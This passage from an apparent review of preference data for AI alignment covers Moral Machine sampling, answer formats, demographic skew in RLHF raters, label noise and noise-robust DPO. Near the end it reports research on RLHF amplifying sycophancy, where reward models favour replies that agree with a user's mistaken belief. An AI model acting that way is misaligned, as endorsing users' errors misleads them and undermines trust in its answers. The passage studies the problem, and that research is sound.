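Nobody selected or paid the visitors. About 586,000, a quarter of the total, gave usable demographic information. Only 27% of these were women, and most visitors who completed the survey had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues suggest that this sample resembles the people most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to adopt them early. That resemblance matters less because the cars also endanger pedestrians who will never buy one.

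To see how much the skew mattered, the researchers compared American visitors with data from the US Census Bureau. They sorted both groups into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, then weighted each visitor by their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the visitors. Twenty cells, with less than 4% of the population, had no visitors, so the researchers dropped them. The five strongest effects barely changed after weighting. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed direction or rank.

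A smaller example shows how weighting works. Suppose 100 volunteers say whether a car should spare a child over an elderly person.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | 50% | 50% |
| Number of volunteers | 80 | 20 |
| Volunteers who would spare the child | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Weight per volunteer | 50/80 = 0.625 | 50/20 = 2.5 |

Without weights, 76% of the volunteers would spare the child. With weights, the 64 younger volunteers who would spare the child count as 40 (64 × 0.625) and the 12 older ones count as 30 (12 × 2.5), so the estimate falls to 70%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because each older volunteer now counts four times as much as a younger one. The effective sample size falls from 100 to 64.

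The 70% is right only if volunteers resemble other people of their age. Suppose the younger volunteers do, but only 10% of older people would visit such a website, and 40% of the rest would spare the child. Then 42% of all older people would spare the child, and the true figure for the public is 61%. If instead 80% of the rest would spare the child, the true figure is 79%, and weighting has moved the estimate further from it. The volunteers' answers are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell which one applies.

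Awad and colleagues acknowledge that weighting for sex assumes that women who took the test are very similar to women who did not, which they call a strong assumption. They could weight only by the four characteristics that both datasets recorded, which did not include religion. Among visitors who completed the full survey, sex and religiosity had the most notable links with moral choices. But even these links were small, at less than ten percentage points, and no preference changed direction between men and women, between conservatives and progressives, or between the religious and the non-religious. That makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that skew within countries produced the main preferences.

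Differences between countries were larger. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a cluster made up mainly of Latin American and French-influenced countries. A worldwide average therefore depends on how much weight each country gets. The researchers could leave the responses unweighted, weight countries by population, or weight every country equally, so that Luxembourg would count as much as India. They considered each option defensible but open to criticism, and left the responses unweighted. Population data can't settle this choice, because it depends on whose views should count.

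### Adding an option for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment because it never offered that option. They recruited people on Prolific who roughly matched the American and British populations in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They randomly assigned about half to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

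When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to all eight questions except the one about saving more or fewer people.

Participants were assigned to a version at random, so demographic skew cannot explain the difference. The forced version also produced preferences in the same direction as the Moral Machine's, even though its sample was much more representative. For sex, fitness and status, the missing option probably distorted the Moral Machine's results more than its skew toward young, male visitors did.

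The two answers about men and women are compatible. If the two random halves were alike, at least 86% of people would both save the women when forced to choose and prefer equal treatment when allowed to. These people may decide by sex only when nothing else separates the groups. This could also explain why the preference for sparing women was weak on the Moral Machine, where visitors could decide by who was crossing legally or by whether the car would have to swerve. Bigman and Gray asked about sex by itself, and their 87.7% would be an effect of 0.75 on the Moral Machine's scale, larger than the one for age.

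In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the unequal options mentioned killing, while the equal one mentioned only treating lives equally. The same policy sounds worse if the car will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated the objection and run a second study, with 843 American MTurk workers, in which the car decided "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. On half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points. It still reached 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for status, but 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. The wording therefore affects support for equality but does not account for all of it.

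Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session, one for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equality for sex, fitness, staying on course, and passengers versus pedestrians, where preferences in the dilemmas had been weak. For species, numbers, age and obeying the law, the most common position favoured one side. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality.

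The sliders are weaker evidence on age than the reply suggests. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own earlier choices, so a visitor who left it there appeared to confirm those choices. The pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider, but the starting point may have influenced them too, as may the 13 dilemmas they had just answered about whom to kill. It remains unsettled whether most people want a car to favour children, since about 80% chose equality in one format and most visitors leaned towards the young in another.

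### The same treatments judged in different ways

The way people express a preference can change which option they favour, even when they can see every option. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Lemli and Landy (2025) looked for such reversals in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, using nine pairs of programmes for treating an invented cancer. In each pair, one programme saved more patients and the other spared patients a symptom, such as chronic depression or painful sores.

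Some participants chose which of two programmes was more ethical to fund, and others rated both. A further group did a matching task, filling in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical. Suppose a painless programme saves 80% of patients and a participant writes that a painful one would have to save 85% to match it. If the painful programme actually saves 90%, the answer implies that the participant prefers it.

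Participants favoured the more effective programme in 85% of matching answers but only 60% of choices and ratings. Choosing and rating gave similar results. In a second study, 138 students did the matching task and either the choice or the rating task about two weeks apart. They favoured the more effective programme 59% of the time when matching and 44% when choosing or rating, so the majority preference reversed within the same group.

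Some of this was ordinary response instability. Averaged over the nine pairs, about 29% of the students' answers reversed in the direction Lemli and Landy had predicted and 17% in the opposite direction. If instability produces equal numbers of reversals in each direction, it accounts for about three-quarters of the total. The remaining 12 percentage points are directional error from the task itself.

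In a third study, participants rated the more effective programme as more ethical when they rated the programmes side by side, but rated the two about equally when they rated them one at a time. The preference disappeared but did not reverse. Lemli and Landy's explanation is that a survival rate is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas anyone can tell that painful sores are bad. About half of the MTurk workers in this study failed an easy comprehension check, but including them did not change the result.

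Preference data comes from side-by-side comparisons, so it may overweight differences that people notice only when they see two replies together, such as length or the number of sources. Users normally see only one reply. The comparison also forces a choice that people may not want to make. Participants in *CoVal* wanted the reply to the manager who would not hire women both to object on moral grounds and to stay neutral in tone, but an annotator choosing between two replies can reward only one of these. A perfectly representative sample would not fix this, because the format affects everyone in it. A developer could measure the effect by assigning formats at random, as Bigman and Gray did.

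### From votes to automated decisions

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting machines act on the Moral Machine's answers. The paper used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. Its method learns a model of each voter's preferences and combines these models into one, which a car would use to hold a simulated vote whenever it faced a dilemma. The car would hold the vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no legal rule settled it.

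Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, many common voting rules would accept the same winner, so designers need not argue over which to use. They also quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes. This works for random errors, but not for a mistake that the format induces in everyone. For example, visitors who used sex only to break a tie would unknowingly be voting for a car that takes sex into account.

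The visitors supplied only about 14 comparisons each, too few to model an individual well. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) therefore groups them by country and lets each country vote, but warns that the results do not show such models are fit for use. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats countries as voters, with 137 in total. This gives Luxembourg and India equal weight, which Awad and colleagues had considered open to criticism.

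In another re-analysis, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted each person's preferences in four datasets. In the datasets on kidneys and food donations, people disagreed mostly about how much a feature should count. In the Moral Machine and a set of chatbot comparisons, they also disagreed about whether it should count for or against an option. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, training a model on pooled preference data has the same average effect on people's welfare as answering each request by copying the choice of a randomly picked annotator. If men made 70% of the choices, the model would in effect follow a man 70% of the time.

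Researchers now use the visitors' answers as a standard for evaluating language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 10,000 such dilemmas and measures their alignment as the distance between their nine average effects and the visitors'. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* makes a similar comparison across many model families. On this measure, a model that ignored sex would count as less aligned than an otherwise identical one that favoured women as much as the visitors did, even though nearly everyone chose to treat men and women equally when Bigman and Gray offered that option.

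## Training models on feedback from different groups

Researchers can test whether demographic skew changes a model by training copies of it on different groups' ratings and comparing what the copies write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with seven language models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. The choice of group changed a model's scores by about four points out of 100, and the method of combining conflicting ratings often changed them more.

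### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Participants judged replies to prompts about gender, some of them hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are so stupid. The replies came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

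Each participant rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity, and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's feelings). This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three people judging each reply.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% refers to odds, because the extended version of the paper (2025) gives the result as an odds ratio of 0.82. At that ratio, if 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of men would. The table converts the other significant gaps in the same way.

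| Group and comparison group | Dimension | Odds ratio | If 40% of the comparison group agreed, this group's share would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 46% |
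| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 28% |

Chance is unlikely to explain most of these gaps. The researchers estimated 70 differences, and chance alone would make fewer than one of them significant at the .01 level on average, but all seven in the table reached roughly that level. Americans and Germans did not differ detectably on any dimension.

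People within each group still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

### How the trained models differed

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used DPO to train a copy of each model on each group's ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies. Averaged over the seven models, toxicity scores were 3.5 points lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The effects were limited to the dimension the group had rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not detectably change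 emotional awareness.

These scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard. Black participants rated the replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they might not agree that the model trained on White participants' ratings was more emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but that does not show which model each group would have preferred.

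The results from the seven models are also not fully independent, because they all learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and a different 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. The experiment did not compare models trained on two random halves of the same group, which would have shown how large a gap chance alone can produce.

### Rating scales and disagreement

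Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the ratings while keeping the full pool of participants. The table compares the effects of these changes with the differences between groups.

| What the researchers changed | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 3.5 points |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points |
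| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 4.4 points |
| All ratings or a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 points |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 20.3 points |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 13.9 points |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training method in which a model writes several replies and learns to favour those that score above the set's average.

Compared with the untrained models, training on every rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, training on averaged ratings lowered it by 22.9, and training on majority votes lowered it by 15.8. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, though an average does not record who dissented, so the advantage over majority voting seems to come mostly from keeping degrees of toxicity rather than from keeping minority views. Ali and colleagues instead conclude that disagreement carries a useful safety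 signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Majority voting also works badly with so few raters. Three people choosing among five ratings will often tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating, a method that lowered toxicity by 14.6 points. Requiring unanimity did worst, lowering toxicity by 3.9 points, but raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so that model had only about 260 replies to learn from.

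The experiment measured how much training reduced toxicity, which is a reasonable goal if annotators are applying a developer's safety policy. It doesn't show which method best represents the participants' views.

### Choosing among 21 models

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations, to study a simpler decision, which of 21 existing models to choose. They repeatedly drew panels of people from their American sample, had each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. They did the same with their British sample.

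Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. In the American sample, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 White people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole but worse ones for people who were not White, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels. These panels probably did better overall because White people were the majority, and leaving everyone else out made the majority's favourite easier to identify.

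No model suited most people. When Americans chose among replies from four models, they picked the most popular model's reply at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Rankings also changed with participants' location. One model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Rankings changed with topic too. One open model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

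*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a much larger sample. It describes recruiting 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to judge 28 models, with separate quotas for groups such as Reform UK supporters and Hispanic Americans.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

The participants in Ali and colleagues' study came from two rich Western countries, the United States and Germany. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries across eight regions. Each participant rated 40 English-language social media comments for offensiveness. The researchers removed anyone who called any of five plainly harmless test comments offensive.

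Ratings varied substantially by region. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students. When each region's ratings were combined, the comment counted as offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa or the two Asian regions. A developer who hired raters in only one of these regions would not have seen that other regions disagreed. But this was one of the most divisive of 4,554 comments, and some regional verdicts may have come from as few as three people, so chance probably made the split look larger than it is.

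Participants also answered a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues sorted people with similar answers into six clusters. The cluster that endorsed all six values most strongly consisted mainly of people from the Indian region, the Arab countries and sub-Saharan Africa, but no cluster matched a region exactly.

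The researchers then measured whether people agreed more with members of their own group than with everyone else, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among regions, the difference was largest for Sub-Saharan Africans, who agreed with one another at 0.14 and with outsiders at 0.10. It was larger still, at 0.18 and 0.12, for a moral cluster whose members cared little about purity and moderately about the other values. But the people who least endorsed the moral statements agreed less with one another than with outsiders.

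Davani and colleagues say that individual moral values shape the regional differences, but the evidence is mixed. Six of the eight regions were significantly more cohesive than expected by chance, but only one of the six moral clusters was. Even in the most cohesive group, agreement was far too low to predict one member's rating from another's.

Language may also have affected the results. All participants reported good English, so they were not representative of many of the countries. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that included China. North Americans are unlikely to have understood less English, so people elsewhere may have been more willing to guess. Comparing ratings of translated comments, or asking people to explain a sample of their ratings, could help separate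 guesses from sincere differences.

### What demographics reveal about an individual

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much annotators' characteristics explain their answers in ten datasets. They split the variance in the ratings into a part due to the text, a part due to characteristics such as age, sex and sometimes attitudes, and an unexplained remainder. The table gives six of the results.

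| Judgment | Annotators' characteristics | The text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Acceptability of everyday conduct (Social Chemistry 101) | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Social bias in online posts (Social Bias Inference Corpus) | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
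| Acceptability of conduct, judged by volunteers in 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

Delphi's training data included the second and third of these datasets. Even for everyday conduct, annotators' characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variance. The rest probably includes personal experience and beliefs that the datasets did not record, as well as the instability in people's responses that the kidney studies measured.

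By comparison, such characteristics explained 72% of the variance in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier attribute the difference to political polarization, but the comparison is uneven because the election data included political attitudes and behaviour, which are much more closely tied to voting than age or race. Their method also assumes that the effects of different characteristics add up, so it would miss an effect that appeared only among, say, older religious women.

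In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) allowed for such combinations. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict how each of 2,614 annotators rated texts in five datasets, which covered offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations, sentiment and intimacy. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

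When the test used new texts but the same annotators as in training, demographics improved the predictions a little and annotators' ID numbers improved them much more. When the annotators were new, demographics barely helped. Almost all the gain from demographics came from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics rather than a common one, because the model had learned the habits of particular people and was using their demographics to identify them.

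These annotators were all American, and the model did not receive their religion or politics, which might predict moral judgments better. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite studies in which demographics improved predictions. But their result agrees with their earlier experiment on toxic comments. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), giving a model separate components for each demographic group did not significantly improve its predictions of individuals' labels.

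The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Suppose women rate the harm of a chatbot's reply at 53 out of 100 on average and men at 48, and ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. Knowing an annotator's sex would then be almost useless for predicting their rating, because sex explains only 1% of the variance and a randomly chosen woman gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen man only 56% of the time.

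Yet the makeup of the pool could decide the label. If a rating above 50 counts as harmful, 55% of women and 47% of men would call the reply harmful, so a majority vote would label it harmful in a large pool of women but not in a large pool of men. Using a larger pool averages out individual differences but doesn't remove the five-point gap between the groups.

Annotators' demographics can explain little about them as individuals and still change a model, as in Ali and colleagues' experiment. A developer therefore has reason to recruit a balanced pool, but not to treat one Black annotator as a spokesperson for Black people or to replace missing annotators with a language model told to answer as a member of their group. Hu and Collier tested such instructions and found that they only modestly improved predictions of people's ratings.

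### When the replies are too alike

Even a balanced pool of annotators can express only the preferences that the available replies allow. In the example of the manager who does not want to hire women, suppose both replies open with a moral objection. An annotator who wants a neutral answer has to choose by length or tone, and the recorded choice will look the same as one made by someone who wanted the objection.

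Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how common this problem is. YouGov, a polling company, recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each country's sample matched to its population. Participants chose among replies the researchers selected to represent different values. Some choices contrasted religious and traditional beliefs with an emphasis on reason and social change, and others contrasted economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

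People in every country varied widely on both contrasts. But when answering in English, all 21 language models leaned towards reason and social change over tradition, and towards individual autonomy over security. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasized security 30% of the time.

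The researchers then examined what a model could learn from such replies. Using the opening prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o simulate an annotator with one clear priority. It chose whichever reply better fitted a given value, such as tradition, though it sometimes chose wrongly. After fine-tuning on these choices, models wrote replies that fitted the value little better than before, even when the candidate replies came from 21 different models.

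The researchers next asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on choices among these replies beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about 50% before. The same GPT-4o judge chose the training replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a value when the candidate replies differ, but not how well they would learn real people's values.

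Even with a request for diversity, about 40% of the sets lacked a traditional reply. The instruction also doesn't specify which values to include, so a moral view that the model rarely generates could still be absent.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

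### Training on representative samples

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes training models on feedback from a representative group chosen by sortition, a lottery that fills demographic quotas and that some citizens' assemblies use. The experiment uses PRISM to compare these models with models trained on feedback from all its raters or only from its representative American sample.

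PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so choosing different people also changes the topics in the training data. The paper warns that differences between the datasets can affect how much training changes a model. Ali and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having everyone rate replies from the same pool.

Training a model on material from a country does not reliably make it more representative of that country's people. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), which scores how well a model's answers represent those of a population, fine-tuning on German data improved the score in 42.5% of comparisons and lowered it in 49.7%. For Mexican data, the figures were 40.8% and 48.5%. The results were no better for the countries the data came from, since German data improved the match to Germans, and Mexican data the match to Mexicans, in 18 of 48 comparisons each.

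## What averaging and training remove and what they leave

The table shows where collecting more moral labels from the same pool would help in the cases described so far. The sizes are on different scales, so the distortions can't be ranked by size.

| Distortion | Size found | Direction | Do annotators share it? | Would more labels cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience on the panel | 9 to 18 points fewer would turn the trolley than among newcomers | Against turning | Experienced workers do | No |
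| Random clicking | Gap between the trolley dilemmas 16 points narrower among people who failed a screener | Towards an even split | No | Only the scatter, not the pull towards 50% |
| Picking the first option | 9 points on an immigration question | Towards whatever comes first | Careless people do | No, and shuffling the options only turns it into random clicking |
| Demographic skew | Models 3.5 points less toxic after training on women's ratings than on men's | Towards the overrepresented group | Within a group, on average | No |
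| Undisclosed chatbot answers | From under 1% to 41% of people flagged, depending on panel and test | Towards the chatbot's choice | Yes, if they use similar chatbots | No |
| Response instability | 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one | Mostly none | Mostly not | Mostly |
| Wording | Average harm rating of 80 for one reactor request and 65 for a reworded one | Depends on the wording | Yes, on average | No |
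| Answer format | 88% saved women over men when forced to choose, but 98% chose equal treatment when they could | Towards the answers on offer | Yes | No |

Response instability is the only one of these problems that more labels would mostly fix, and even that is partly an inference. Keswani and colleagues measured how often individuals changed their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the earlier kidney study, notes that it did not assess whether participants' combined judgment was stable.

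### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose five annotators judge the same pair of replies, and each has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer. "Wrong" could mean departing from the designers' policy or from the annotator's own settled view. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three people err:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If one shared leaning causes all the errors, the five annotators err on the same items, and the fifth adds nothing. The next table includes two cases outside these extremes. In every row, each annotator is wrong 20% of the time.

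| Where the errors come from | Wrong verdicts, 1 annotator | 5 annotators | 25 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| Half from a shared leaning, half from slips | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| A shared leaning only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A third of items mislead 60% of people, the rest nobody | 20% | 23% | 28% |

In the last row, voting makes the labels worse, because a larger panel reproduces the majority's mistake more reliably. Error rates above 50% occur. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of people's choices contradicted the true reward in two simulated robot tasks where the designers knew it. People may have been judging something other than what the designers rewarded, which is also a risk with moral instructions.

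As with chatbot answers, inter-annotator agreement would mislead a developer here. Two annotators agree 68% of the time in the first row and 100% of the time in the third.

Annotators can also resemble one another without all leaning the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) treat resemblance and a shared lean as separate problems in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that annotators under strain, for example from disturbing content, come to prefer replies that validate the user's feelings. If 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to pick the validating reply, that reply's share of all labels rises by three points, however many labels the developer collects.

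The other problem is that people who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may give similar answers. This makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. With 1,000 annotators in five teams of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each team, the effective number of annotators is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

Doubling the size of each team would raise this only to 49, but doubling the number of teams would raise it to 96. These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than comparing chatbot replies.

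### What random flips do to a reward

Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, as InstructGPT's mostly did, so there are no multiple labels to combine for each comparison. Averaging happens only during training, when the reward model (or the main model, under DPO) fits one pattern to many similar comparisons.

Suppose each label has the same chance, e, of recording the opposite of what the annotator would have chosen with care. If a share p of careful annotators would prefer Reply A, the share recorded for A is

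e + (1 − 2e)p

When the flip rate e is 10%, a true 80% preference for A becomes 74% in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward falls by about a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.05. A still has the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

Random flips shrink the gap in log-odds more when agreement is stronger. A true 55% becomes 54%, which shrinks the gap by a fifth, while a true 99% becomes 89%, which shrinks it by more than half. Like random clicking, the flips make near-unanimous judgments look contested, and collecting more labels does not restore the lost part of the gap.

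A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it during training. The method in *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) replaces the usual penalty for each label with

[(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example of a model that gives A a probability of 73%, the penalty was 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. With e at 10%, the corrected penalties are 0.19 and 1.44. If the annotator really prefers A, nine labels in ten will be A and one will be B, so the average corrected penalty is 0.31, the same as the original penalty for an accurate label.

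The correction needs more comparisons to reach the same guaranteed accuracy. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many, where e is the flip rate, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. The correction also assumes that every comparison is equally likely to have a flipped label.

### When the errors collect in one kind of content

In a set of 8,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them about religion, 800 flipped labels spread evenly would give a flip rate of 10% on every topic and reverse no preferences. If all 800 fell on the religious comparisons, the overall rate would still be 10%, but the rate on religion would be 80%. A reply about religion that 80% of people prefer would then get only 32% of the labels, and its reward advantage of 1.39 would become a disadvantage of 0.75. The model would learn the reverse of people's preferences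 on religion while still learning their actual preferences on other topics, and more labels with the same fault would only make it more confident.

An error that shifts all ratings in the same direction can be harmless if it affects all content equally. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the grades hardly changed their scores on two standard tests, probably because a uniform shift keeps most replies in the same order. On one of these tests, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.757 when the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half. A panel that rates everything ten points too harshly may therefore do less damage than one that is too harsh only about sex.

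Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when an error of this kind changes a model's behaviour. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. Their result depends on pairs of replies in which one agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake. For each pair, they convert the share of people who prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, the gap in reward that would produce that share. If the average log-odds across these pairs is above zero, and the reward formula fits people's preferences, the reward model will on average score agreement higher than correction. Training the main model lightly on that reward then makes it more sycophantic.

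The average log-odds can be against agreement even when most people prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs, because a few near-unanimous judgments can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly below zero.

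To measure how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's objection to a right answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled many replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This shows that a tilt in the reward carries over to behaviour, but not that annotators caused the tilt, because a reward model may also fail to identify the correct answer.

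Training can magnify a small tilt. In the example of strained annotators, a shift from 50% to 53% changes the reward gap by 0.12. Under the standard formula for training against a reward, that change multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. Sincere preferences grow by the same rule, so training leaves the error in place without favouring it over them.

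### Experiments with deliberate flips

Early experiments on language models mostly studied errors that didn't favor any particular kind of reply. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's choices as correct and trained a smaller model with DPO on corrupted versions of them. In one version every label was equally likely to flip, while in two others flips were more common when the replies had similar scores. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

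When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels flipped. Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than its type, but none of the types they tested pushed the labels in a consistent direction.

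They also tried keeping only pairs where one reply was clearly better. This removed more than half the data but still helped when flips were concentrated on close calls. It didn't help when flips were equally likely on every pair. The filter used the same reward model that defined the truth, and no real developer has such a model. On moral data, the filter would also remove the questions that divide people.

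Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the average reward from 0.99 to 0.88 under ordinary DPO, while the corrected version stayed at 0.99. They gave the corrected version the flip rate, and the task had a clear right answer.

In a later experiment, *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained a model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data after reversing some labels, either at random or with a bias towards shorter replies. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the trained model ranked the two replies correctly. Dr. DPO is an earlier method designed for noisy labels. GAPO, which the paper introduces, gives less weight to a comparison if a small change to the model would greatly weaken the model's learned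 preference between the two replies.

| Method and type of flip | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| DPO, favouring short replies | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 |
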